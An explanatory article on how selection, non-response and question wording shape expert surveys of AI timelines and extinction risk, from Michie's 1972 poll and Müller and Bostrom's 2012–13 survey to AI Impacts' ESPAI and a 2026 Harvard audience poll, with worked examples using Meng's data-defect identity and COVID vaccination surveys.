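# Selection effects in who gets asked about AI timelines and risk

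## What is a selection effect, and where does it enter a survey about AI?

Surveys of experts are a common source of evidence on when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at most kinds of work and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The results depend partly on whom a survey reaches and who replies. A selection effect is a difference between participants' answers and those of the population they represent, caused by how the participants came to be included. It arises only if inclusion is linked to the opinion being measured. Picking people who came to a lecture on the subject very likely creates such a link, while picking people by coin toss does not.

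In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University on a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, he and the physicist Greg Kestin asked the audience how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had put nearly the same question to researchers who had published AI papers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that their median answer was 5%, which leaves a roughly tenfold gap to explain.

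The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. They also answered a slightly different question. Kestin and Soares told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. AI had also progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Kestin and Soares list all of these differences but do not try to estimate how much of the gap each one accounts for.

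Another item on their form used the wording of a well-known 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. All three groups were given the same statement, so its wording cannot account for the differences. A steady rise in concern cannot account for them either, because the students were surveyed after the voters but agreed less often.

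### What the surveys measure

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI Impacts uses two such levels in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. For both, respondents are asked to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury.

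Other surveys ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no fixed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes only non-physical work and caps running costs. A machine could therefore qualify as AGI under LEAP's definition but fall well short of HLMI.

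An extinction-level risk estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. The Harvard question is one way to elicit this estimate. AI Impacts used three questions in 2023: one with no time limit, one limited to the next 100 years, and one that specified human inability to control AI as the cause.

### From the field to the headline

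Believing that AI carries a serious risk of extinction can change a person's chance of being counted in a survey at several points, starting years before anyone writes the questionnaire. A student who believes this may stay out of AI research, or may go into it to make AI safer. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice could lower risk estimates among AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how selection can bias forecasts of AI timelines. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. People who start out optimistic about AI seem more likely to join the field, and those who think human-level AI is close seem more likely to work on AGI. In one collection of predictions, the median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside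 AGI. AI Impacts treats such gaps as a rough upper bound on the bias, because differences in knowledge could explain some or all of them. Better sampling would not remove this bias, because even a survey of every AGI researcher would include only people who chose to work on AGI.

The target population is the people whose views a survey claims to describe, and the sampling frame is the list or place from which the organisers draw the people they ask. For ESPAI in 2023, the target was AI researchers, and the frame was about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six conferences and journals. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics such as FAccT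 and AIES. If researchers there worry less about extinction than about discrimination or privacy, leaving them out raises the average concern about extinction. The frame also misses laboratory staff who do not publish, and their absence could raise or lower the result.

Organisers may then invite only some of the people on the list. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors at two conferences, so the choice of whom to invite did not depend on their opinions. In 2023 it wrote to all 20,066 people whose addresses it could find, and about 8% of the messages failed. Choosing people by hand is riskier, because an organiser who fills a panel from personal contacts may get people from the same social circle who share some of its views. Opt-in canvassing, such as an open letter with a public signature form, has no invitation list and collects views from whoever chooses to reply, so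 nobody can work out anyone's chance of selection.

Response propensity is the probability that an invited person takes part in a survey. Unit non-response occurs when an invited person does not take the survey, as happened with about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023. The reasons people don't respond matter more than how many don't. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Mitchell's absence distorts the average only if people with full inboxes think differently from the rest (she suspects they are more senior), whereas Dietterich's criticism is itself the reason his views are missing from the results.

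AI Impacts tried to keep cases like Dietterich's rare by paying respondents and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. The *FAQ* also acknowledges that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to reply, but estimates that they make up at most about a tenth of respondents.

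Item non-response occurs when a respondent skips a question or leaves before reaching it. Someone who finds talk of extinction silly might give a date for HLMI and then close the page. In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question at random, which is why only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the version that Kestin and Soares later adapted.

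Finally, selection also enters when someone decides which answers the public hears. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine such warnings into one article. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that prominent figures supported the warning. Tom's Hardware put one safety researcher's ten-year estimate in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Colleagues with less dramatic opinions, or with no resignation to announce, were less likely to be covered. Journalists also report survey results selectively. They covered the 2023 ESPAI mostly as a 5% chance that AI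 wipes out humanity, although 68% of respondents had also rated good outcomes from HLMI as more likely than bad ones.

### Who is an AI expert?

Surveys of "AI experts" have no agreed target population. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts on questions such as how many states and companies will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. The Institute for Security and Technology asked 111 national security professionals, including military officers and civilian officials, about AGI and loss of control. The latest ESPAI, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, again surveyed people who had published at top AI venues. LEAP surveys a mix of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as a separate group of superforecasters, who were chosen for their strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

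Each meaning of the word calls for its own frame, and each frame has its own gaps.

| "AI expert" means | A possible frame | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Author of AI papers | Author lists of chosen conferences and journals | Company staff who do not publish; authors at other venues |
| Employee of a leading laboratory | Staff lists, which the companies hold | Academics; people who refused to work there or resigned |
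| Safety researcher | Staff of safety organisations, guests at their events | People who judged the risk small and took other work |
| Economist | University departments, professional associations | Most people who have built an AI system |
| Skilled forecaster | Rankings from past tournaments | Specialists who never entered one |

An organiser who chooses to survey safety researchers makes high risk estimates likely before anyone answers. This is fine if the report describes the respondents as safety researchers, but a headline that attributes their answers to "AI experts" is misleading because readers will make their own assumptions about who was surveyed.

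### Wording, date and knowledge

Two groups can also give different answers for reasons unrelated to selection. Question wording is the easiest of these to isolate, because a researcher can randomly assign different versions of a question within one sample. When AI Impacts did this in 2023, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, though the two definitions describe nearly the same achievement. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Because respondents were assigned to versions at random, selection cannot explain these differences.

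When surveys ask different questions, a difference in their results is weak evidence about the people surveyed. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents their replies as very different from the story about extinction. But a researcher can put 5% on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, so the two results may not conflict.

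The date of a survey also affects its results, more for some questions than for others. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, fourteen months apart, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts added four venues to the frame between rounds, but respondents from the original two gave answers similar to everyone else's, so a change of opinion is the likelier cause. On the extinction question later used at Harvard, the median stayed at 5% and the mean barely moved, from 15.7% to 16.2%. This makes it harder to attribute the whole Harvard gap to the survey date, though opinion may have shifted faster after 2023. Asking the same people twice makes changes of opinion easier to isolate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 LEAP panellists gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale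 of technological importance, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. New recruits cannot have caused that rise, although the panellists who stay for nine months may differ from those who drop out.

Expertise is the hardest explanation to separate from selection, because both predict that specialists will differ from everyone else. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. Thinking about the subject may reveal the danger, or people who already feel the danger may think about it more, and the survey data alone aren't enough to tell which. In the Harvard poll, before the talk, attendees' familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their risk estimates. Newcomers and self-described experts arrived with similar views, which hints that this audience differed from other people more in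 choosing to attend than in what they knew. However, only ten of the 89 people in the analysis called themselves experts, and all of them had come to the same event.

People can disagree about AI even when they have the same knowledge and use the same definitions. Sarma et al. observe that colleagues with similar training and the same evidence still often disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Even a survey of well-informed people can therefore give different results depending on who is asked.

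### Representing experts and forecasting well

The 2023 ESPAI's forecasts could be badly wrong even if every AI researcher in the world had answered, which would have eliminated coverage error and non-response and made the results represent the field exactly. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, a group that expects one in 2047 and the other in 2116 is wrong by decades about at least one of them. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

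An unrepresentative group can still be right. Residents who call the fire brigade are a biased sample of their street, but they may be the ones who can see the smoke. Safety researchers may be unrepresentative of AI researchers because they noticed a real danger early, or because they were already anxious, and we can't tell which by measuring how unusual they are. Superforecasters are unrepresentative by design, since organisers choose them for their past accuracy.

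The two properties therefore need separate tests. Representativeness is tested by comparing the people who replied with the population, as AI Impacts did when it looked up demographic details of researchers who had not responded. This test matters most when the question is what a profession believes. For example, AI Impacts uses its results to rebut the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that rebuttal doesn't depend on whether the worriers are right. To test accuracy, one compares forecasts with events. A useful benchmark is the forecast that randomly chosen people would make if they became well informed, which AI Impacts uses to define the bias of optimistic experts, but nobody can observe that group directly. Forecasts of HLMI in 2047 can't be scored yet either, so tests of accuracy have to start with nearer questions. In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting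 Research Institute asked LEAP how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of that year.

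## How far can selection move an answer?

Non-response moves a survey's average by an amount that depends on two things: the share of people who didn't answer, and how differently they would have answered. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction. The 150 who reply give a mean of 16%, and the other 850 would have given a mean of 10%. The mean for all 1,000 is then 0.15 × 16 + 0.85 × 10 = 10.9%, so the respondents' mean is 5.1 points too high. In general, the population mean is an average of the two groups' means, weighted by their sizes. Subtracting it from the respondents' mean gives:

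error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

In the example, the error is 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 points. With a 90% response rate, the same six-point difference would give an error of 0.6 points. A low response rate causes no error if respondents and non-respondents hold the same views, because the second factor is then zero. The organisers know the response rate and the respondents' mean, but they can't work out the non-respondents' mean from the replies alone.

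An equivalent formula uses each person's response propensity. Someone twice as likely to reply counts, on average, twice as much in the result. The respondents' mean is therefore roughly an average of everyone's answers weighted by propensity, and its expected distance from the plain average is:

error ≈ covariance of propensity and answer ÷ average propensity

The covariance is positive if people who would give higher answers also tend to be more likely to reply. Suppose half of a field would answer 4% and has a 10% chance of replying, while the other half would answer 20% and has a 20% chance of replying. The true mean is 12%, but the respondents' mean is about 14.7%. If a reminder or a payment doubles everyone's chance of replying, the response rate rises from 15% to 30%, but the error stays at about 2.7 percentage points. Extra replies reduce this error only if they come disproportionately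 from the half that is less likely to reply.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the same error into three factors:

error = data defect correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation

Here f is the fraction of the population that answers, and the standard deviation measures how much opinions vary across the population. The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the population, between taking part and the answer a person would give. Replacing propensity with actual participation (1 for yes, 0 for no) in the covariance formula gives the identity. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of participation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle factor, √((1 − f)/f). The identity holds exactly however people came to take part, provided they report their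 answers accurately.

For a survey with a 15% response rate, the middle factor is √(0.85/0.15), or about 2.38. With a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 20 points, the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 20, or about 2.4 points. A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic, since answers to the 2023 ESPAI's main extinction question had one of 23 points.

The usual margin of error does not account for a selection error of 2.4 points. For the 2,778 replies ESPAI received in 2023, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.7 points either way. By Meng's formula, the average of those replies would typically be as far off as the average of about 71 randomly chosen people. This effective sample size is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by the square of the correlation, which here is 0.176/0.0025. Inviting ten times as many people from a field ten times as large would not raise it, because it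 depends on the fraction who answer, not their number.

A correlation of 0.05 between holding an opinion and replying to a survey is larger relative to the possible range than it would be in most research, where it would count as tiny. If half the population holds an opinion and 15% of the population replies, the correlation cannot exceed 0.42, even when every respondent holds the opinion. Correlations much smaller than 0.05 can also make a survey far less accurate. Meng estimated one of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large 2016 election survey, meaning that they were slightly less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

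Meng could estimate the correlation only because the election gave the true result. A sample includes only people who took part, so it can't be used alone to measure directly how participation varies with opinion. No one has recorded every AI researcher's view on extinction, so any figure for their data defect correlation is a guess or an inference from indirect evidence.

### A test with vaccination records

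In early 2021, several surveys asked US adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and the true figure was available because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count.

| Survey | Recruitment | Typical number of replies | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
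|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Text messages and emails to households | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Standing panel, recruited by post | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in ten waves out of eleven. Delphi-Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the true figure. Its effective sample size for estimating national uptake was below 10 in April. The Household Pulse had lost over 99% of its effective sample size by May.

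Education was part of the reason. People with no schooling beyond high school made up 39% of US adults but only 21% of Delphi-Facebook's sample, even after its organisers had reweighted the replies by age and gender. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse did adjust for education and race, and it was still far off. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, which neither large survey adjusted for, also played a part. When they reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as Delphi-Facebook had, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with Delphi-Facebook's 11. Most of Axios-Ipsos's advantage came from how it had recruited people, which included lending tablets to panellists without internet access. However, two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the benchmark.

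Vaccination surveys in Germany and India had similar errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points among adults under 60, with most surveys overestimating the rate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the Facebook survey in India overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, while a designed survey about a tenth of its size was 14 points too high.

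The Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani, disputed this lesson in *Big data, big problems* (2021). Responding to an earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues, they argued that the calculated correlation reflects every kind of error, including respondents misreporting their vaccination status. Bradley and colleagues accept that these other errors make the figure a general index of data quality rather than a literal correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated. The same problem would arise in AI surveys if a researcher entered 5% to mean "small, but I have no idea", because following up with non-respondents cannot remove that error.

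Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected that they had built the survey to detect changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do well if its bias stays constant. By early May, its ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed closely with the CDC's (a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even in late March, when the agreement was poor, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well. This is a good defence of using the survey to rank states, and it would also be a reason to use ESPAI to track changes in opinion rather than to measure opinion at any one time.

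The defence works less well for trends. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccine uptake was rising. This could happen even if people's habits of answering surveys stayed the same. Early in 2021, vaccination depended largely on eligibility rules. Later it depended more on personal choice, which may be correlated with willingness to answer a survey. Repeated surveys of AI researchers could misstate trends in the same way if opinions on AI risk became more strongly correlated with willingness to reply.

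### Shares and medians

News reports about AI risk more often quote shares and medians than means. A share is a kind of average, since each person counts as 1 or 0, so all the formulas above apply to it. But the effect is easier to see through a propensity ratio: how many times as readily people above some threshold reply as people below it. Dividing the observed odds by this ratio gives the true odds. As a formula, if the observed share is s and the ratio is k:

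true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Suppose 40% of respondents state a risk of at least 10%, and researchers with that view are three times as likely to reply as the rest. The true share among all the researchers invited would be 0.4/(0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. With an overall response rate of 15%, about a third of the more worried researchers would have replied, compared with one in nine of the rest.

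The 40% figure is a fair approximation of the 2023 ESPAI results. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On this general question, 37.8% gave the worst category at least 10%, and 57.8% gave it at least 5%. On the three questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, and was highest when the question was about humans failing to control AI.

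The table applies several propensity ratios to these results. The ratio concerns people at or above the threshold at the head of each column.

| They reply, compared with others | At least 10%, general question | At least 10%, loss-of-control question | At least 5%, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as readily | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| Equally readily (the observed result) | 38% | 51% | 58% |
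| 1.4 times as readily | 30% | 43% | 49% |
| Twice as readily | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| Three times as readily | 17% | 26% | 31% |

A ratio of only 1.4 is enough to remove the majority that gave at least 5%, so the claim that "most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance" of such an outcome is fragile. That ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 in Meng's terms. The claim that a substantial minority see at least a 10% chance is much sturdier, since even a ratio of 3 leaves about one researcher in six at that level.

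Shares can also show how selection affects medians. A median of at least 5% means that at least half of people answer 5% or more, so the ratio of 1.4 that removes the majority also pushes the median below 5%. Selection in the other direction could raise it. On the general question, the median would reach 10% if people who answer below 10% were about 1.65 times as likely to reply as people who answer 10% or more. Selection weaker than these two ratios would leave the median between 5% and just under 10%, where about a fifth of respondents placed their answers. A median that doesn't move between surveys is therefore weak evidence that selection has stayed the same.

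### Bounds that need no assumption

We can put bounds on the true share without guessing any ratio. If 15% of a population replies and 40% of the replies are above a threshold, those people make up 6% of the population. The true share must then lie between 6%, if none of the non-respondents would have answered above the threshold, and 91% (6% + 85%), if all of them would have.

The bounds are so wide because they allow for implausible patterns of response. The true share could be 6% only if every researcher above the threshold replied and fewer than one in ten of the others did. It could be 91% only if every researcher below the threshold replied and about one in fifteen of those above it did. Neither case is credible, because busy people ignore email whatever they think about AI. The width of the range always equals the non-response rate, so even with a 60% response rate, an observed 40%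 would be compatible with anything from 24% to 64%.

When fewer than half of the people asked reply, their answers alone can't rule out any value for the median of the whole group, because the non-respondents are a majority and could all have given that value. If 15% reply and their median answer is 5%, the median for everyone asked could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

About 2,700 people answered the general question in 2023, and 37.8% of them, or roughly 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI venues, gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. This lower bound holds whatever the people who ignored the invitation believe, and it is enough to rebut the claim that nobody in the field is worried. Estimating how common the worry is requires some assumption about the non-respondents.

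### Is a threefold ratio plausible?

When the 2023 results appeared, readers argued online about how strong the selection could have been. One sceptic thought that researchers with little concern about AI risk might never have opened the survey, and pointed out that some medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. A defender replied that the objection should be quantified. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the 40% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more would correspond to about 20% of the researchers invited. The defender thought such a large difference unlikely, because the invitation was vague and gave no obvious reason for opinions on risk to affect response rates so much.

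The defender also noted that response rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between groups such as academics and industry researchers, or junior and senior authors. If opinion affected response about as much, in either direction, the true share would be somewhere between 30% and 50%. Even a twofold effect seemed surprising for something so indirectly related to the decision to reply, since a single decision can't have many separate influences that large.

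The sceptic was unconvinced, partly because a computer science professor had found the survey's results out of line with the opinions of friends and colleagues. But friends and colleagues are also a selected group, and it is harder to see how they were selected than it is for a list of published authors. The defender's number is the better argument, though it relies on an analogy. Differences in response between academia and industry suggest the scale of the effect, but opinion could affect response more or less than employer does.

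The vaccine surveys suggest that a twofold ratio is plausible. In mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate of uptake was 17 points too high. If true uptake was between 50% and 60%, vaccinated adults were a little over twice as likely as others to appear in its results, even after weighting. The comparison with ESPAI is loose, because this ratio also reflects people who don't use Facebook and any respondents who misreported their status, whereas the ESPAI ratios concern only researchers who received an invitation. Still, in this measured case, a trait related to people's opinions was strongly linked to inclusion, though the organisers didn't intend it.

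Another way to judge the ratio is to add up the opinion-driven behaviour that people have noticed. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which refusals for reasons of opinion might account for about 10% of non-respondents, a figure it considers too high. If 10% of non-respondents did refuse for such reasons and would all have given a risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the observed 40% falls to about 37% and the 58% to about 53%.

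Eager safety researchers, at most about a tenth of respondents, could also inflate the results. Removing a full tenth, and harshly assuming that all of them gave at least a 10% risk, lowers the 40% to about 33% and the 58% to about 53%. Applying both corrections gives about 30% and 48%, close to what a propensity ratio of 1.5 would produce. A threefold ratio would require a much stronger link between opinion and participation than these two groups can explain, perhaps through traits such as age or seniority that affect both.

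## Do people who attend AGI conferences expect AI sooner?

People who attend AGI conferences tend to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. Two surveys, in 2012–13 and 2018, asked AGI attendees and other researchers the same questions. In the first, the AGI attendees' median date was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups'. In the second, they expected the more extreme kinds of automation in about half the time that other researchers did. Neither survey can show whether these people went into AGI research because they already expected success soon, or expect it soon because of what they have learned there.

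### The early polls

The oldest known poll on the subject predates AGI conferences by decades. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, traces the questionnaire to a meeting of ten specialists on Lake Como in June 1972, where Donald Michie gave each participant one copy for the first day and one for the last. It asked when machines would have roughly the intelligence of adult humans, on a scale from five to fifty years. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists the larger group's answers: one person chose 10 years, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. About half of those who replied saw a negligible risk that machines would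 eventually take over human affairs, and most of the rest saw a substantial risk.

Michie did not explain how he picked the 67. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) wrongly describe them as the audience of a lecture series at University College London. Michie based his article on those lectures, but he polled computer scientists from two countries.

In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, polled their audience, which included many prominent AI researchers and every living participant in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the unpublished results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

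Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel got very different answers from 21 people at AGI-09, an AGI conference in Washington (*How long until human-level AI?*, 2011). Seventeen were doing AI research, six of them as PhD students, and nobody recorded how many people had declined. The wording explains part of the difference from AI@50. One AGI-09 milestone was the Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation, and this is probably easier than simulating every aspect of intelligence. But the same people's median date for a 50% chance of Nobel-quality scientific work by AI was 2045, so a harder milestone did not push their dates back by much. A magazine article on the survey, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), describes the AI@50 voters as handpicked academics who mostly did not work on AGI. It still concludes that the two polls broadly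 agreed, which is hard to reconcile with 82% of the AI@50 voters answering "never" or more than 50 years.

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a conference on machine intelligence and handed out a paper questionnaire. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median date respondents gave for a 90% chance of such a machine was 2150, later than the median of 2075 for passing the Turing test in the earlier survey at AGI-09. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* summarises another 2011 poll, which let people at that year's AGI conference define AGI however they liked.

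| Poll | Replies | Milestone | Middle answer, or median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67, of whom 63 answered this question | Adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | Later than 2056 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21, number asked unknown | Turing test | 2040 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35, about 41% of those asked | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
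| AGI-11, 2011 | 60, from over 200 registrants | AGI, self-defined | Nearly half said before 2030 |

The last three polls resemble each other more than they resemble AI@50, but they are not independent evidence. Müller and Bostrom report significant overlap between the people at the 2011 Oxford conference and those at AGI-09. Sandberg and Bostrom called their participants "an already self-selected group" and suspected that some had come in groups with similar views. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), added in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that the people who tend to answer such surveys seem to share a fairly similar mental model.

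### One questionnaire for four groups

Müller and Bostrom's own survey removes the differences in wording and most of the difference in date. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent the same short questionnaire to four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, in Thessaloniki, many of them critical of large claims about AI progress.
- AGI: participants in two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on AGI and one on its impacts and risks.
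- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

The survey defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than the one AI Impacts later used under the same name. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming no major disruption to science. They also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (described on the form as existential catastrophe).

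| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% / 50% / 90% chance of HLMI | Good or extremely good outcome | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 41% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 61% | 19% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 60% | 21% | 8% |
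| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 52% | 31% | 18% |

The outcome columns show mean probabilities. The AGI attendees' dates differ less from those of the most cited authors than their reputation would suggest. The gap between the median dates is ten years at the 50% point, five at the 90% point and two at the 10% point. The mean dates for the 50% point are almost the same (2073 and 2072), although a few extremely late answers dominate those means. The ten-year gap is also smaller than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts in Grace and colleagues' surveys of published authors.

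The groups differed much more about what would follow HLMI than about when it would arrive. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the median TOP100 author gave a 50% chance. The AGI group's mean probability of existential catastrophe was three times as high as TOP100's. The choice of groups therefore affects this survey's risk estimates more than its timelines.

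Müller and Bostrom describe the split over outcomes as one between theoretical groups (PT-AI and AGI) and technical ones (EETN and TOP100). "Theoretical" fits the AGI group badly, because they also report that the vast majority of its participants do technical work. Connection to Müller and Bostrom distinguishes the groups at least as well. The PT-AI and AGI groups had been to conferences the two organised or hosted, whereas most of the others had probably never heard of them. The PT-AI group's median date was close to the technical groups', yet its members gave existential catastrophe more than twice the probability that the technical groups did. People may have come to these events because they were already interested in or worried about the long-run consequences of AI, whatever they thought about dates.

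The pooled results depend heavily on the mix of groups. AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies. The overall median of 2040 is the same as theirs, while every other group's median was 2048 or later. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome from 31% to about 25%, and that of existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%. Those weights are no less arbitrary than the original ones, since they would give a Greek professional association almost half the say. But the abstract's statement that "experts" see about a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome still depends on an arbitrary mix of groups.

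### The people who did not reply

Müller and Bostrom worried that researchers who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who gave a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, wrote to them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that people who talked of imminent superintelligence were ignoring the failure of all work in AI, and that even writing such questions was a waste of time. His objection kept his opinion out of the results, as Thomas Dietterich's did when he refused to answer AI Impacts.

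The invitation may have put off others like him. Müller and Bostrom kept phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" out of the questions to avoid associating the survey with a particular camp. But they said in the invitation letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, though they also asked people to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile.

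To find out what the majority who had not responded thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 of them, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to reply. Three did. The one from PT-AI gave a 50% date decades later than the group's median but somewhat earlier than its mean. The two from TOP100 gave dates averaging about 2025, well before the median of 2050. Müller and Bostrom warned that the sample was tiny, but concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

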